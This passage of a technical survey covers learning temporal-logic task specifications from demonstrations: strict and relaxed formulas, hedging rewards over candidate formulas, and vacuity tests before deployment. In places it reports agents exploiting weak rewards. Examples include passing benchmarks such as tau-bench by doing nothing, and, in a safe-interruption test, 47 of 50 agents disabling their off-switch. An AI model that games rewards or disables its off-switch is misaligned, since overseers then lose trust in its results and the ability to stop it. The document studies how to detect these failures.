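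This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the temporal structure also has to describe the task. A version of E that mentions only *charge*, *lava*, *water* and *dry* still memorizes the timing through its nested X operators.

The condition is harder to meet when the learner invents its own propositions. Shehab and colleagues' method learns a label for each grid cell together with the reward machine, so the designer doesn't have to supply any. In the warehouse grid, it correctly separated the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the danger zone from the other cells. But the labels are tied to cell positions. If someone moved the pickup point, its label would stay on the old cell, and the robot would go to the wrong place even with a correct reward machine. Shehab and colleagues suggest learning the labels from perception instead, which could let a label follow the object it describes.

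Chou and colleagues show that a demonstration in a second environment can reveal a requirement that the first left out. A simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding obstacles. The learner was given the location of each region and had to find the formula. From a demonstration on one floor plan, it learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine but missed that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the most efficient route on that floor plan visits them in that order anyway. On another floor plan, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the learner recovered the full formula, and a planner then used it on a new floor plan. Here the first formula was too weak, but a change of map can also expose an accidental order, because a demonstrator who has no reason to keep to it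 will probably drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

### The case for erring on the strict side

A designer who has to risk one of the two errors has some reason to prefer a formula that is too specific. If the robot can reliably satisfy such a formula, and the formula isn't also too weak, the robot does the task. If it can't, the reward stays low, so the designer can see that something is wrong, whereas a robot that exploits a weak formula earns full reward. Corrections to an overly specific formula are also easier to collect. A teacher can remove F nw from D by charging once in the south-east, which is safe, but to show a learner that its formula wrongly permits lava, someone has to produce or simulate a run through lava.

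Chou and colleagues turn this preference into a guarantee for the regions where propositions hold. The demonstrations usually fit several possible boundaries for a region. Suppose they fit any charging pad whose left edge lies between 2.0 and 2.3 metres along a wall and whose right edge lies between 3.1 and 3.6 metres. Positions from 2.3 to 3.1 metres are certainly on the pad, so a robot that has to reach the pad should aim for them. A robot that has to avoid the pad should stay below 2.0 or above 3.6 metres, where it is certainly off the pad.

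Let Θ be the set of boundary parameters θ that fit the demonstrations, and let S(θ) be the region θ defines. The guaranteed inside is the intersection of S(θ) over all θ in Θ, and the guaranteed outside is the intersection of their complements. Because the true parameters belong to Θ, the true region contains all of the guaranteed inside and none of the guaranteed outside.

Write p⁺ for "certainly inside region p" and p⁻ for "certainly outside it". A strict version of the gridworld task is then

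F charge⁺ ∧ G lava⁻ ∧ G(water⁻ ∨ (charge⁻ W dry⁺)).

Every run that satisfies this formula satisfies T. This requires each proposition to err in the direction that makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. Shrinking all the regions would not have worked, because a smaller water region triggers the drying rule less often, which weakens the formula.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the formula's structure and the demonstrator's cost function, and that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. If a demonstration isn't locally optimal, the true boundaries may not be in Θ and the guarantee fails. In the quadrotor experiment, the guaranteed regions grew with each added demonstration and matched the true regions exactly after four. But the guarantee covers only regions. The coffee formula learned from a single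 floor plan lacked an ordering clause, and being more cautious about the coffee machine's location would not have added it.

Strictness is also safer with a planner than with reinforcement learning. If no run satisfies the strict formula, a complete planner reports failure and the robot can stay where it is, but a reinforcement learning agent still produces a policy. That policy may cross lava if the reward is always 0, and on the slippery route the agent takes an avoidable 40% risk. Erring on the side of strictness is therefore a sensible default only if the designer checks that the robot can satisfy the formula with high probability.

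### Satisfying an impossible formula as far as possible

*A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) describes a planner that can depart from a formula it can't fully satisfy, since one unmet minor requirement can otherwise make a whole task infeasible. The user sets a penalty for each kind of departure. In one example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. Getting the bread from a bakery instead has a penalty of 5, getting the ice cream from a nearby shop has a penalty of 7, and leaving out the ice cream has a penalty of 12. The planner minimizes the path length plus a weight λ times the total penalty. If the supermarket has no ice cream, the planner sends the robot to the shop as long as the trip adds less than 5λ to the path.

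This method could make D usable on the map without the north-west charger. The user would set a small penalty for replacing *nw* with any other charger and allow no departure from the lava clause. The robot would then charge in the south-east, as T requires. The user only has to know that the robot may use a different charger, not that the learner memorized one. However, Kamale and colleagues assume that the map is fully known and that movements always succeed.

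*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not use a model of the robot's dynamics. In one task, the robot must visit five regions, some of which are walled off by obstacles. Normally the automaton advances only when the robot's position makes the right propositions true. The method also lets it advance when they are not true, with a penalty that depends on the violation. A path planner looks for the collision-free route with the lowest penalty, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot to follow that route from waypoint to waypoint. Cai and colleagues tested the method on a car and a quadrotor.

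Both methods start from a formula that the designer supplies, so neither study measured how well relaxation repairs a formula that memorized its demonstrations. Cai and colleagues' fallback also applies only when a task is infeasible, meaning that every policy satisfies it with probability 0. On the slippery map, E can be satisfied with probability 0.6, so it counts as feasible, and their objective gives the robot no incentive to leave the demonstrated route for the safe one.

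## Rewarding several candidate formulas at once

To relax a formula by hand, a user has to say which departures from it are minor. A learner that weighs many candidate formulas already has some information of this kind, because well-supported requirements tend to appear in most candidates and doubtful ones in only some. It loses this information if it picks a single formula. Planning with uncertain specifications, introduced by Shah and colleagues, keeps the whole probability distribution over formulas and uses it as the reward.

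### Four criteria

A run either satisfies a single formula or doesn't, but "satisfying a distribution" has no single meaning. Shah and colleagues offer four. Let P(φ) be the probability of candidate φ, and let s(τ, φ) be 1 if trace τ satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. The reward J(τ) at the end of a run is then one of these:

- Most likely: J(τ) = s(τ, φ\*), where φ\* is the most probable formula.
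- Maximum coverage: J(τ) = Σ s(τ, φ), summed over all candidates with equal weight.
- Minimum regret: J(τ) = Σ P(φ) s(τ, φ), summed over all candidates.
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas, added in order until their total probability reaches at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses the risk level δ.

They recommend maximum coverage when several experts have each supplied a formula, and minimum regret when a learner has inferred the formulas from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

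Regret usually means the shortfall from the best reward any policy could have earned. Maximizing the weighted sum minimizes the average shortfall, because the best achievable value for each formula doesn't depend on the policy. But it can still leave a large shortfall on a single formula. Elsewhere in decision theory, "minimax regret" means minimizing the largest shortfall.

The criteria disagree most when the candidates conflict. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid visiting one corner of a small map, and a third with probability 0.8 requires it. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas because it maximizes the number of formulas satisfied, while minimum regret satisfies the third.

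### A strict formula and a loose one

The paper's main worked example has two candidates. The loose one, with probability 0.7, requires the agent to avoid a threat and reach waypoint W2. The strict one, with probability 0.3, also requires it to reach waypoint W1 before W2. Under minimum regret, a run can end in three ways:

| Run | Strict (0.3) | Loose (0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, then W2 | satisfied | satisfied | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
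| Straight to W2 | violated | satisfied | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |
| Into the threat | violated | violated | −1 |

The agent therefore visits W1 first, although the formula that requires it is probably wrong. Under the "most likely" criterion, both successful runs would earn 1, and any discounting would give the run that skips W1 a higher return.

The candidates' probabilities affect which policies are optimal only when no policy can satisfy every candidate with probability 1. If some policy can, it earns the maximum reward of 1, and a policy that has any chance of violating a candidate earns less. Every optimal policy then satisfies all the candidates, including one with a probability of 0.01.

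Suppose instead that the detour through W1 succeeds with probability a and otherwise ends in the threat, while the direct route always succeeds. The detour's expected reward is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 and the direct route's is 0.4, so the agent takes the detour only if a is above 0.7. This threshold equals the loose formula's probability, and the same holds for any such pair.

To compute the reward, the agent has to remember its progress under every candidate. Shah and colleagues run the formulas' automata side by side, so that each state of the combined automaton records what remains to be satisfied under each formula. Here the two automata have four and three states, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur. For example, no run satisfies the strict formula while violating the loose one.

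### The same reward in the gridworld

Rewarding several candidate formulas at once can correct for a weak formula even when that formula has a higher probability than the target. Suppose the learner gives the weak formula C a probability of 0.7 and the target T a probability of 0.3, and the reward arrives at the first charge, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Charging wet after 5 steps satisfies C but violates T, so it is worth (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.59 = 0.24. Drying off first and charging after 9 steps satisfies both and is worth 0.39, so the robot dries off. If T's probability falls below about 0.17, the discount for the 4 extra steps outweighs the gain from satisfying T, and the robot charges wet.

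The target T doesn't have to be one of the candidates. B and C are each too weak, but T is B ∧ C, so a robot that satisfies both satisfies T.

Hedging also helps with D after someone removes the north-west charger. Under D alone every run then earns the same reward. Suppose instead that the learner starts with equal probabilities for C, T and D and applies the clause-counting likelihood. Minimum regret then ranks the remaining runs correctly:

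| Run without the north-west charger | Reward after 2 demonstrations | Reward after 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Dry off, charge in the south-east | −0.52 | −0.938 |
| Charge wet in the south-east | −0.90 | −0.998 |
| Stand still, or cross lava | −1 | −1 |

The difference in reward between charging properly and standing still shrinks as the learner grows more confident in D. After five demonstrations, it is only 0.06. With the earlier penalty of 0.01 per move, a robot 12 moves from the charger would lose 0.12 getting there, so it does better to stay where it is. Maximum coverage ignores the probabilities, so it would keep the difference at 4, but it would also give far-fetched candidates as much weight as likely ones.

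The slippery map is harder to fix. Under the threshold rule, the robot chooses the safe south-east route only if T's probability is above 0.6, the success rate of the slippery north-west route. But after two demonstrations that end in the north-west, a learner choosing between T and D assigns T a probability of only 0.2, so the robot still takes the slippery route.

### Setting the table

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the dinner-table task. A robot had to place eight objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl placed in that order, which leaves 8!/3! = 6,720 valid orders. Their earlier inference method, applied to 30 human demonstrations, gave a probability distribution over 25 candidate formulas, in which the true formula was only the fourth most probable. They chose this distribution because it was the most uncertain of those available.

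They trained a Q-learning agent in simulation under each criterion except maximum coverage. At each step the agent chose which object to place, and the placement succeeded 80% of the time. They then ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation, counting violations of the true rules and distinct placement orders. A reward that is too weak shows up as violations, and one that is too specific shows up as few distinct orders.

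| Criterion | Formulas | Automaton states | Violations, 20 robot runs | Violations, 20,000 simulated runs | Distinct orders, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot broke that rule in about half of the simulated runs. Only 6,720 valid orders exist, so the 10,215 distinct orders in that row include invalid ones.

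A rough calculation makes the row comparable with the others. Dropping the rule about the small plate and the bowl, or the rule about the two plates, doubles the number of permitted orders to 13,440. A robot that picked uniformly at random from these orders would break the missing rule half the time and produce about 10,400 distinct orders in 20,000 runs, close to the number Shah and colleagues counted. Its 9,920 successful runs would include about 5,200 distinct valid orders.

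On that estimate, going from one formula to three removed more than 99.8% of the violations and reduced the valid variety by only about 6%. Going from three formulas to 25 removed ten more violations in 20,000 runs, but cut the number of distinct orders by 60% and made the automaton almost nine times as large. The 21 least probable formulas share at most 10% of the probability. They can still restrict the robot this much because it loses no reward by obeying a compatible formula, however improbable.

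Shah and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off among the risk of violations, creativity and computation. Small differences in the violation counts deserve less weight. Three violations and five are statistically indistinguishable, and the paper gives only one set of counts per criterion, so it doesn't show how much the counts would vary if the agents were retrained. The robot runs on their own are even weaker evidence, since zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

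The loss of variety did no harm in these tests because every object was available. It could do harm on the half-set table from earlier, where no run satisfies the fork-before-spoon rule. Under minimum regret, the robot would still get a higher reward for finishing that table correctly, as long as at least one candidate formula omitted the rule.

### When the candidates share a gap

The chance-constrained policy with three formulas left out the true formula, which ranked fourth, but still broke the rules in only 13 of 20,000 runs. The reason is probably the same as for B and C. By the inclusion result, a robot that satisfies all its candidates does the task if the candidates together imply the target. Hedging therefore works only if every true rule follows from the candidates together.

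The method that produced the table-setting candidates would leave such a gap in the gridworld. In the formulas that Shah and colleagues infer, an ordering can depend only on conditions fixed before the run starts, such as whether the meal includes soup. The drying rule, however, depends on whether the robot steps in water during the run. An unconditional rule to visit the drying tile before charging would reject the demonstrations in which the robot stayed dry. Unless the designer defines a proposition for "charging while wet", every candidate that fits the demonstrations permits it, so a reward averaged over those candidates permits it too.

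The protection also shrinks as the distribution over formulas narrows. In a simulated task with waypoints in a fixed order, the same inference method kept fewer distinct formulas as the number of demonstrations grew. This is good if the remaining formulas are correct, but repeated demonstrations can also concentrate the probability on formulas that are too strict, as the work on interactive training showed.

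A weighted sum can even reward breaking a safety rule. Suppose F nw has a probability of 0.7, T has 0.3, and every route to the north-west charger crosses lava. Crossing earns 0.4 and charging safely in the south-east earns −0.4, so the robot crosses. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) avoids this by having the designer supply the safety formula instead of learning it. It learns a probabilistic automaton from demonstrations, with probabilities that express the demonstrator's preferences, and then looks for a strategy that completes the task without ever violating the safety formula.

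Computation limits how many candidate formulas a designer can use, because in the worst case the combined automaton grows exponentially with their number. Combining 25 unrelated formulas with 193 states each would produce about 10⁵⁷ states. The table-setting formulas needed only 3,025 because they shared most of their clauses. Combined with the 256 possible states of the table, this gave 774,400 states for Q-learning. Shah and colleagues sped up learning by using each placement to update the estimates for every automaton state at once, which works because a placement changes the table in the same way whatever the formulas are.

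### Keeping several formulas but acting on one

Later research has seldom trained an agent on a distribution of inferred formulas, and in several studies the agent is uncertain about something else. *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023) gives the agent a known formula and an unreliable event detector. If the detector reports event a with probability 0.8 and event c with probability 0.2, the agent keeps both versions of the remaining task, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. It updates these weights as it acts, whereas the weights in planning with uncertain specifications stay fixed during a run. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* likewise spreads probability over the states of one learned reward machine. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*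 (2026), the formula is given and the agent is uncertain about the environment.

Other methods handle uncertainty during inference and then return one formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) accounts for errors in recording by grouping each observed trace with similar ones, then returns a minimal formula that accepts at least one trace from each group.

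*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closer to hedging. A vision-language model proposes short programs, based on one to three demonstrations, that translate a scene into goals, orderings and constraints. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if the demonstrator had intended it. A constraint scores higher if few low-cost ways of doing the task would have satisfied it by accident. For example, if the demonstrator keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, that is strong evidence for an "upright" constraint. The method maintains a weighted pool of programs, but the robot executes only the best one. After one demonstration, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning directly with a vision-language model, and after three it was 28 points higher. Zandonati and colleagues did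 not compare it with a robot that hedged over the pool.

Their robot can make a new plan for each scene, so it can easily switch to another program if someone notices a mistake. A reinforcement learning agent would have to retrain, so choosing a single formula is riskier for it.

Ambiguous instructions raise the same problem. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) considers the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may have to avoid A only if it goes to C, or whichever goal it chooses. The system returns both formulas with plausibility scores and lets the user choose, for instance by comparing a planned path for each. The stricter reading implies the looser one, so a minimum-regret agent would avoid A whenever it could do so reliably. The user's choice matters only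 if avoiding A takes substantial effort or is risky.

### Preparing for the worst candidate

An agent could also maximize the lowest reward that any candidate gives it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies this idea to numerical rewards and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) considers a finite list of rewards that is known to contain the right one. Its policies track the total reward collected so far under every candidate, much as the combined automaton tracks progress under every formula.

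The list of candidate formulas has to be limited. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that worst-case planning over every reward consistent with the demonstrations can rate all policies as equally good. Formulas have a similar problem. For any run x that nobody demonstrated, the formula "anything except x" accepts all the demonstrations and rejects x. Every new run therefore violates some candidate, so a new run that dries off gets the same worst-case score as one that drives into lava.

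*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects averaging and worst-case planning. It concerns language models trained on human feedback, where the learned reward r for an answer is uncertain. Its pessimistic score is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the possible rewards. A very large β gives the ordinary average and a β near zero gives the worst case. In the example with W1 and W2, β = 1 lowers the score of the direct route from 0.4 to −0.07, while the scores for satisfying both formulas or neither stay at 1 and −1.

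Pessimism about the formula can lead the robot to take more risks in the environment. Because the direct route scores lower, the agent takes the dangerous detour when the detour's probability of success is above 0.46, instead of 0.7. On the slippery map, if D has a probability of 0.3 and T has 0.7, minimizing regret sends the robot to the safe south-east charger, but the pessimistic score sends it over the slippery tile to satisfy D.

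### Updating the weights by voting

Theoretical work on learning from correct answers gives a guarantee for a weighted vote. The learner answers a question and then sees one correct answer, but never finds out whether its own answer was also correct. A robot that attempts a task and then watches a teacher do it gets the same kind of feedback.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a simple example of how fitting the data can fail. Under a strict reward only the answer 0 is correct, and under a loose one both 0 and 1 are. If the answer in every demonstration is 0, a maximum-likelihood learner may answer 0 to the questions it has seen and 1 to all others, because its answers to unseen questions don't affect the likelihood. If the strict reward is the true one, this learner is wrong on every new question. A learner that tried to satisfy both rewards would always answer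 0.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) analyses a voting rule that rewards several candidates at once. When the rule is applied to a finite list of formulas, each formula starts with equal weight. The learner chooses the run whose accepting candidates have the most total weight, which is the minimum-regret choice. After the teacher's demonstration, the learner removes every candidate that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts it but rejected the learner's own run.

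After each mistake, the learner removes the candidates that accept only its own run and doubles the weight of those that accept only the demonstration. This never increases the total weight. The learner chose its run because the candidates accepting it weighed at least as much as those accepting the demonstration, so the candidates it removes weigh at least as much as the ones it doubles. The learner never removes the true formula, and doubles its weight after every mistake. With 25 candidates, the true formula starts with 1/25 of the total weight, so after M mistakes it has at least 2ᴹ/25 of the total. This share can't exceed 1, so the learner makes at most four mistakes, however many rounds there are.

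The guarantee holds when the true formula is on the list and every demonstration is correct. Dewasurendra extends the argument to continuous families of rewards and to imperfect demonstrators, though the vote can then take a lot of computation. A robot would also need a new demonstration from the same starting situation after each attempt, and it could make its few mistakes at any time, including after deployment.

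## Testing for weakness before deployment

A designer would rather find such mistakes in a simulator than after deployment. The tests that take the least work need only the formula itself or a few simulated episodes, while those that take more need a trained agent and someone to watch what it does. It makes sense to run the easier tests first, since a formula that fails one doesn't need the rest.

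### Before any training

Some faults can be found from the formula alone. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes checks for time-bounded requirements that use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a trace satisfying a given formula. The validity check runs the solver on both the formula and its negation. If no trace satisfies the negation, the formula accepts every trace. The redundancy check looks for a trace that violates one clause while satisfying all the others. If none exists, the clause adds nothing. *STLSat* (2026) provides a solver for STL and notes that such checks are especially useful for formulas extracted automatically from data, because these may contain redundant or contradictory clauses.

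A redundancy check would catch the earlier candidate rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava, because that rule adds nothing to C. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers the general case and shows that a formula has a simpler equivalent exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

These checks ignore the map, so they can't reveal that the clause G ¬(lava ∧ water) has no effect on a grid where no tile is both lava and water. The random satisfaction rate can reveal this because uniformly random actions produce every feasible trace with positive probability. A formula with a rate of exactly 1 therefore accepts every feasible trace. To test a single clause, the designer removes it and recomputes the rate. If the rate is exactly the same, the clause excludes nothing that the other clauses allow on this map.

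In small environments, a designer can compute exact rates quickly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues encoded the grid, the robot's colour sensor and the formula together in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure in which a program can count satisfying runs without listing them. Computing each rate took 0.4 seconds on average. In a larger environment, the designer has to estimate the rate from sampled episodes. If B has a true rate of 0.999, there is a 37% chance that a thousand random episodes will all satisfy it, in which case the designer can't distinguish it from *true*.

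Rates between the extremes are harder to interpret because no threshold separates weak formulas from good ones in general. Under the earlier assumptions, C has a rate of 0.2 and T has a rate of 0.05. But a robot that starts beside a charger may satisfy T half the time by accident, so a high rate is only a reason to examine a formula more closely. C ∧ F nw has a lower rate than C but still lets the robot charge while wet, so a low rate doesn't rule out weakness.

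A designer can also score a few fixed policies that are plainly wrong. Standing still is the easiest to write. On a dry tile, it earns the full reward under A, B, and V (the earlier formula that requires charging only after the robot has stepped in water), but nothing under C.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this into a rule for evaluating language models. A metric is acceptable only if an agent that does nothing scores lower, by some margin, than a reference agent, and nobody should optimize against a metric that fails this test. In one case, which involved moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code and gave a perfect 1.0 when both produced nothing. Oracle produced nothing on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, and an empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

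The same thing happened in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests and the grader mainly checks the final state of a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks by returning immediately. In some airline tasks, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. B has the same weakness because it only forbids something.

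For some tasks, standing still is acceptable, so the designer should decide in advance which fixed policies ought to fail. This is harder to decide for a policy that heads straight for the nearest charger, because on many maps that is the correct behavior. If a puddle lies on the way, however, the policy satisfies C and violates T. A perfect score is therefore not suspicious in itself, and someone has to inspect the run to see whether the robot went through a puddle.

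### Strengthening one part at a time

Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, observes that most verification tools give a counterexample when a system fails but no further information when it passes. A pass may still hide an error in the formula. The next test is to make the formula stricter in one place and check whether the same recorded runs still pass. If they do, that part of the formula did not affect the result.

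In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman replace an occurrence of a proposition with *false* if it is under an even number of negations, and with *true* if the number is odd. For this count, "water → x" is treated as "¬water ∨ x". Both replacements make the formula harder to satisfy. The test takes little computation, since a program only has to evaluate each recorded trace again for each replacement.

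T has five places to strengthen:

| Replacement in T | Result on this grid | Successful traces that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| *dry* becomes *false* | F charge ∧ G ¬lava ∧ G(water → G ¬charge) | Those that never charge after touching water |
| *charge* in the drying rule becomes *true* | F charge ∧ G ¬lava ∧ G ¬water | Those that never touch water |
| *water* becomes *true* | No feasible trace satisfies it | None |
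| *charge* in F charge becomes *false* | *false* | None |
| *lava* becomes *true* | *false* | None |

Only the first two replacements are informative. The other three make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the parts they replace always look necessary. *Lava* would look necessary even on a map without lava. To detect a G ¬lava clause that has no effect, the designer has to drop the clause and compare random satisfaction rates, as above.

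Checking the demonstrations against the first replacement shows whether they support the drying rule. Demonstrations in which the teacher crossed water, dried off and then charged violate the stricter formula, so the permission to charge after drying mattered there. If the teacher had stayed dry every time, all five would satisfy the stricter formula. Ball and Kupferman call such a result weak vacuity if the recorded runs never exercised the permission but more runs might, and strong vacuity if no run of the system can, for example because a wall cuts off the drying tile.

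Ball and Kupferman quote Beer and colleagues' experience with new hardware designs, where typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs. Beer and colleagues reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

### How often a rule does any work

A trained policy can avoid a rule that the demonstrations exercised. Lorenzo Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* therefore applies the strengthening test to the policy's own runs. The main example is a version of FrozenLake in which one cell carries the label *act* and another the label *reset*. The formula is

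F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

so an agent that visits *act* must later visit *reset*. One path does both on its way to the goal. Another avoids *act* altogether. Each takes eight moves, avoids the holes and earns the same reward. Replacing *reset* with *false* turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids *act* still passes, so the reset rule did no work there, while the other path now fails.

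For a policy π and an occurrence ψ in a formula φ, the conditional vacuity score is the fraction of successful runs that also pass the strengthened formula:

vac(ψ, π) = P(π, strengthen(φ, ψ)) / P(π, φ).

Every run that satisfies the strengthened formula also satisfies φ, so the score ranges from 0, when ψ mattered in every successful run, to 1, when it mattered in none. The score is undefined if the policy never satisfies φ.

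Suppose a robot trained under T succeeds in 90 of 100 test episodes. In 63 of the 90 it never charges after touching water, and in the other 27 it crosses water, dries off and charges. The score for *dry* is 63/90 = 0.7, so the drying rule made a difference in 30% of the successes.

The score is most informative for V, which is G ¬lava ∧ G(water → F(dry ∧ F charge)). A robot that stands still on a dry tile always satisfies V. Replacing *charge* with *false* turns the second clause into G ¬water, which the idle robot also satisfies, so its score for *charge* is 1. If two of the five demonstrations never entered water, the demonstrations score 0.4. The gap suggests that the robot is avoiding water, which the teacher entered and dealt with.

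A high vacuity score may be unavoidable on a given map. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest score any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with probability at least η. On a map where the robot can safely cross the puddle, dry off and charge, the floor for *dry* under T is 0. If a wall blocks the drying tile, the floor is 1, because no successful robot can charge after getting wet.

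The floor can also lie in between. Suppose the only wet route succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in lava, while a dry route always succeeds. If η is 0.95, a robot can take the wet route at most a quarter of the time, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. At that limit, its vacuity score is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, the lowest that any sufficiently reliable policy can reach. A robot that always stays dry scores 1, so only 0.21 of its score reflects the policy's choice. In small environments, Bacchiani finds the floor by listing action plans or by solving a series of linear programs over how often a policy visits each state.

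A second comparison uses other trained policies with nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. Bacchiani subtracts their average vacuity score from that of the policy under study, and calls the result the matched-reference excess. In FrozenLake, 50 agents trained with each of three rewards:

- With a 0/1 reward for satisfying the formula, the mean excess was +0.24, and it was positive for 44 of the 50 agents.
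- With shaping based on distance to acceptance, the mean excess was −0.17.
- With the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula, it was −0.07, and the confidence interval included zero.

The environmental floor was 0, so nothing on the map forced agents to leave the reset rule unused, but the 0/1 reward still encouraged them to do so. One likely reason is that an exploring agent that reaches *act* by chance gets no reward unless it also finds *reset*, so its early successes tend to come from paths that avoid both. The pattern persisted across changes in reward size and learning settings and with another learning algorithm, but FrozenLake is the only environment in the study that showed it.

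### Six explanations behind a success rate

Bacchiani sorts results into six regimes, using existing benchmarks and published gridworlds. Most of the names describe what a comparison between training methods reveals:

| Regime | What the audit observes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use a clause to different degrees, and the training reward affects how much | The reset rule in FrozenLake |
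| Invariance | Every training method leaves the clause with the same role | In Taxi, every trained policy avoided the condition that triggers a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | Policies differ, but the training reward doesn't explain the difference | In an office world, 300 policies always succeeded, and each permitted order of collecting coffee and mail went unused in about half |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | In a test of safe interruption, 47 of 50 agents with the task reward disabled the off-switch, while agents trained on the formula never did |
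| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some methods fail to find it reliably | In a 9 × 9 grid, shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs and the 0/1 reward in none, even after two million episodes |
| Ablation hazard | The proposed change to the formula can't serve as a valid experiment | Most parts of 173 published specifications |

The learnability split can keep a designer from loosening a good formula, though it reveals little about weak ones. In the 9 × 9 grid, a designer who tried only the 0/1 reward might have concluded that the formula was impossible.

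Matched excess and invariance matter more here because in both, a robot may reach a perfect success rate without ever showing how it behaves when a rule applies. In the Taxi case, uniform avoidance of the maintenance condition doesn't prove that the environment forces it, which only the floor could show. If a later map makes the condition unavoidable, the success rate so far gives no evidence of what the taxi will do.

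Bacchiani recommends preferring the policy that exercises the clause and adding tests that force the trigger to occur. The second suggestion is safer. Under T, a robot that walks around a puddle behaves correctly, and one that wades in just to dry off again is no better. Starting some test episodes with the robot standing in water shows whether it dries off, without changing its usual behavior.

The study computed its scores exactly, which limited it to small environments. Larger ones require sampling, and a score of 0.7 from 90 successful episodes, for example, has a margin of error of about 0.09. The study also used only handwritten formulas, so its results don't show how often formulas inferred from demonstrations contain idle parts.

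### Why weakening a clause and retraining can mislead

Bacchiani proves that a designer cannot always tell whether a clause influenced training by weakening or removing it, training a second agent and comparing the two agents.

If φ implies ψ, any policy that satisfies φ with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas under a 0/1 reward, by the earlier inclusion result. The same holds under the potential-based shaping used in the study, where the shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The final potential has one value for accepted runs and a lower one for rejected runs, so a policy's expected total is c + k P(π, φ), where P(π, φ) is the probability that policy π satisfies φ, and c and k are constants with k positive. Maximizing this total therefore maximizes the probability of satisfying φ.

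In the gridworld, a designer might train one robot under T and another under C. If the reward arrives at the end of a fixed-length episode, drying off first is optimal for both. Both robots may therefore learn to dry off, and the designer may conclude that the drying rule is unnecessary, even though C still accepts charging while wet. If the robots behave differently, the cause may be random tie-breaking among C's many optimal policies.

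Some such comparisons can still be useful despite the theorem. If discounting breaks the tie under C in favour of charging wet, the two robots should behave differently. The theorem also doesn't apply if no policy can satisfy the stronger formula with certainty.

To make the test valid, Bacchiani compared two objectives that don't imply each other. In FrozenLake, one required the agent to visit *act* and the other forbade it. Both were fully achievable with the same task reward. All 50 agents trained on each objective learned to satisfy it, and the two groups visited very different cells. The distance between their distributions was 0.618 on a standard measure, while random seeds alone would be expected to produce a distance of at most 0.026. This result mainly confirms that the measurement can detect an influence when one exists, since an agent rewarded for visiting a cell ought to visit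 it. It doesn't show how much the reset rule influenced training in the original formula.

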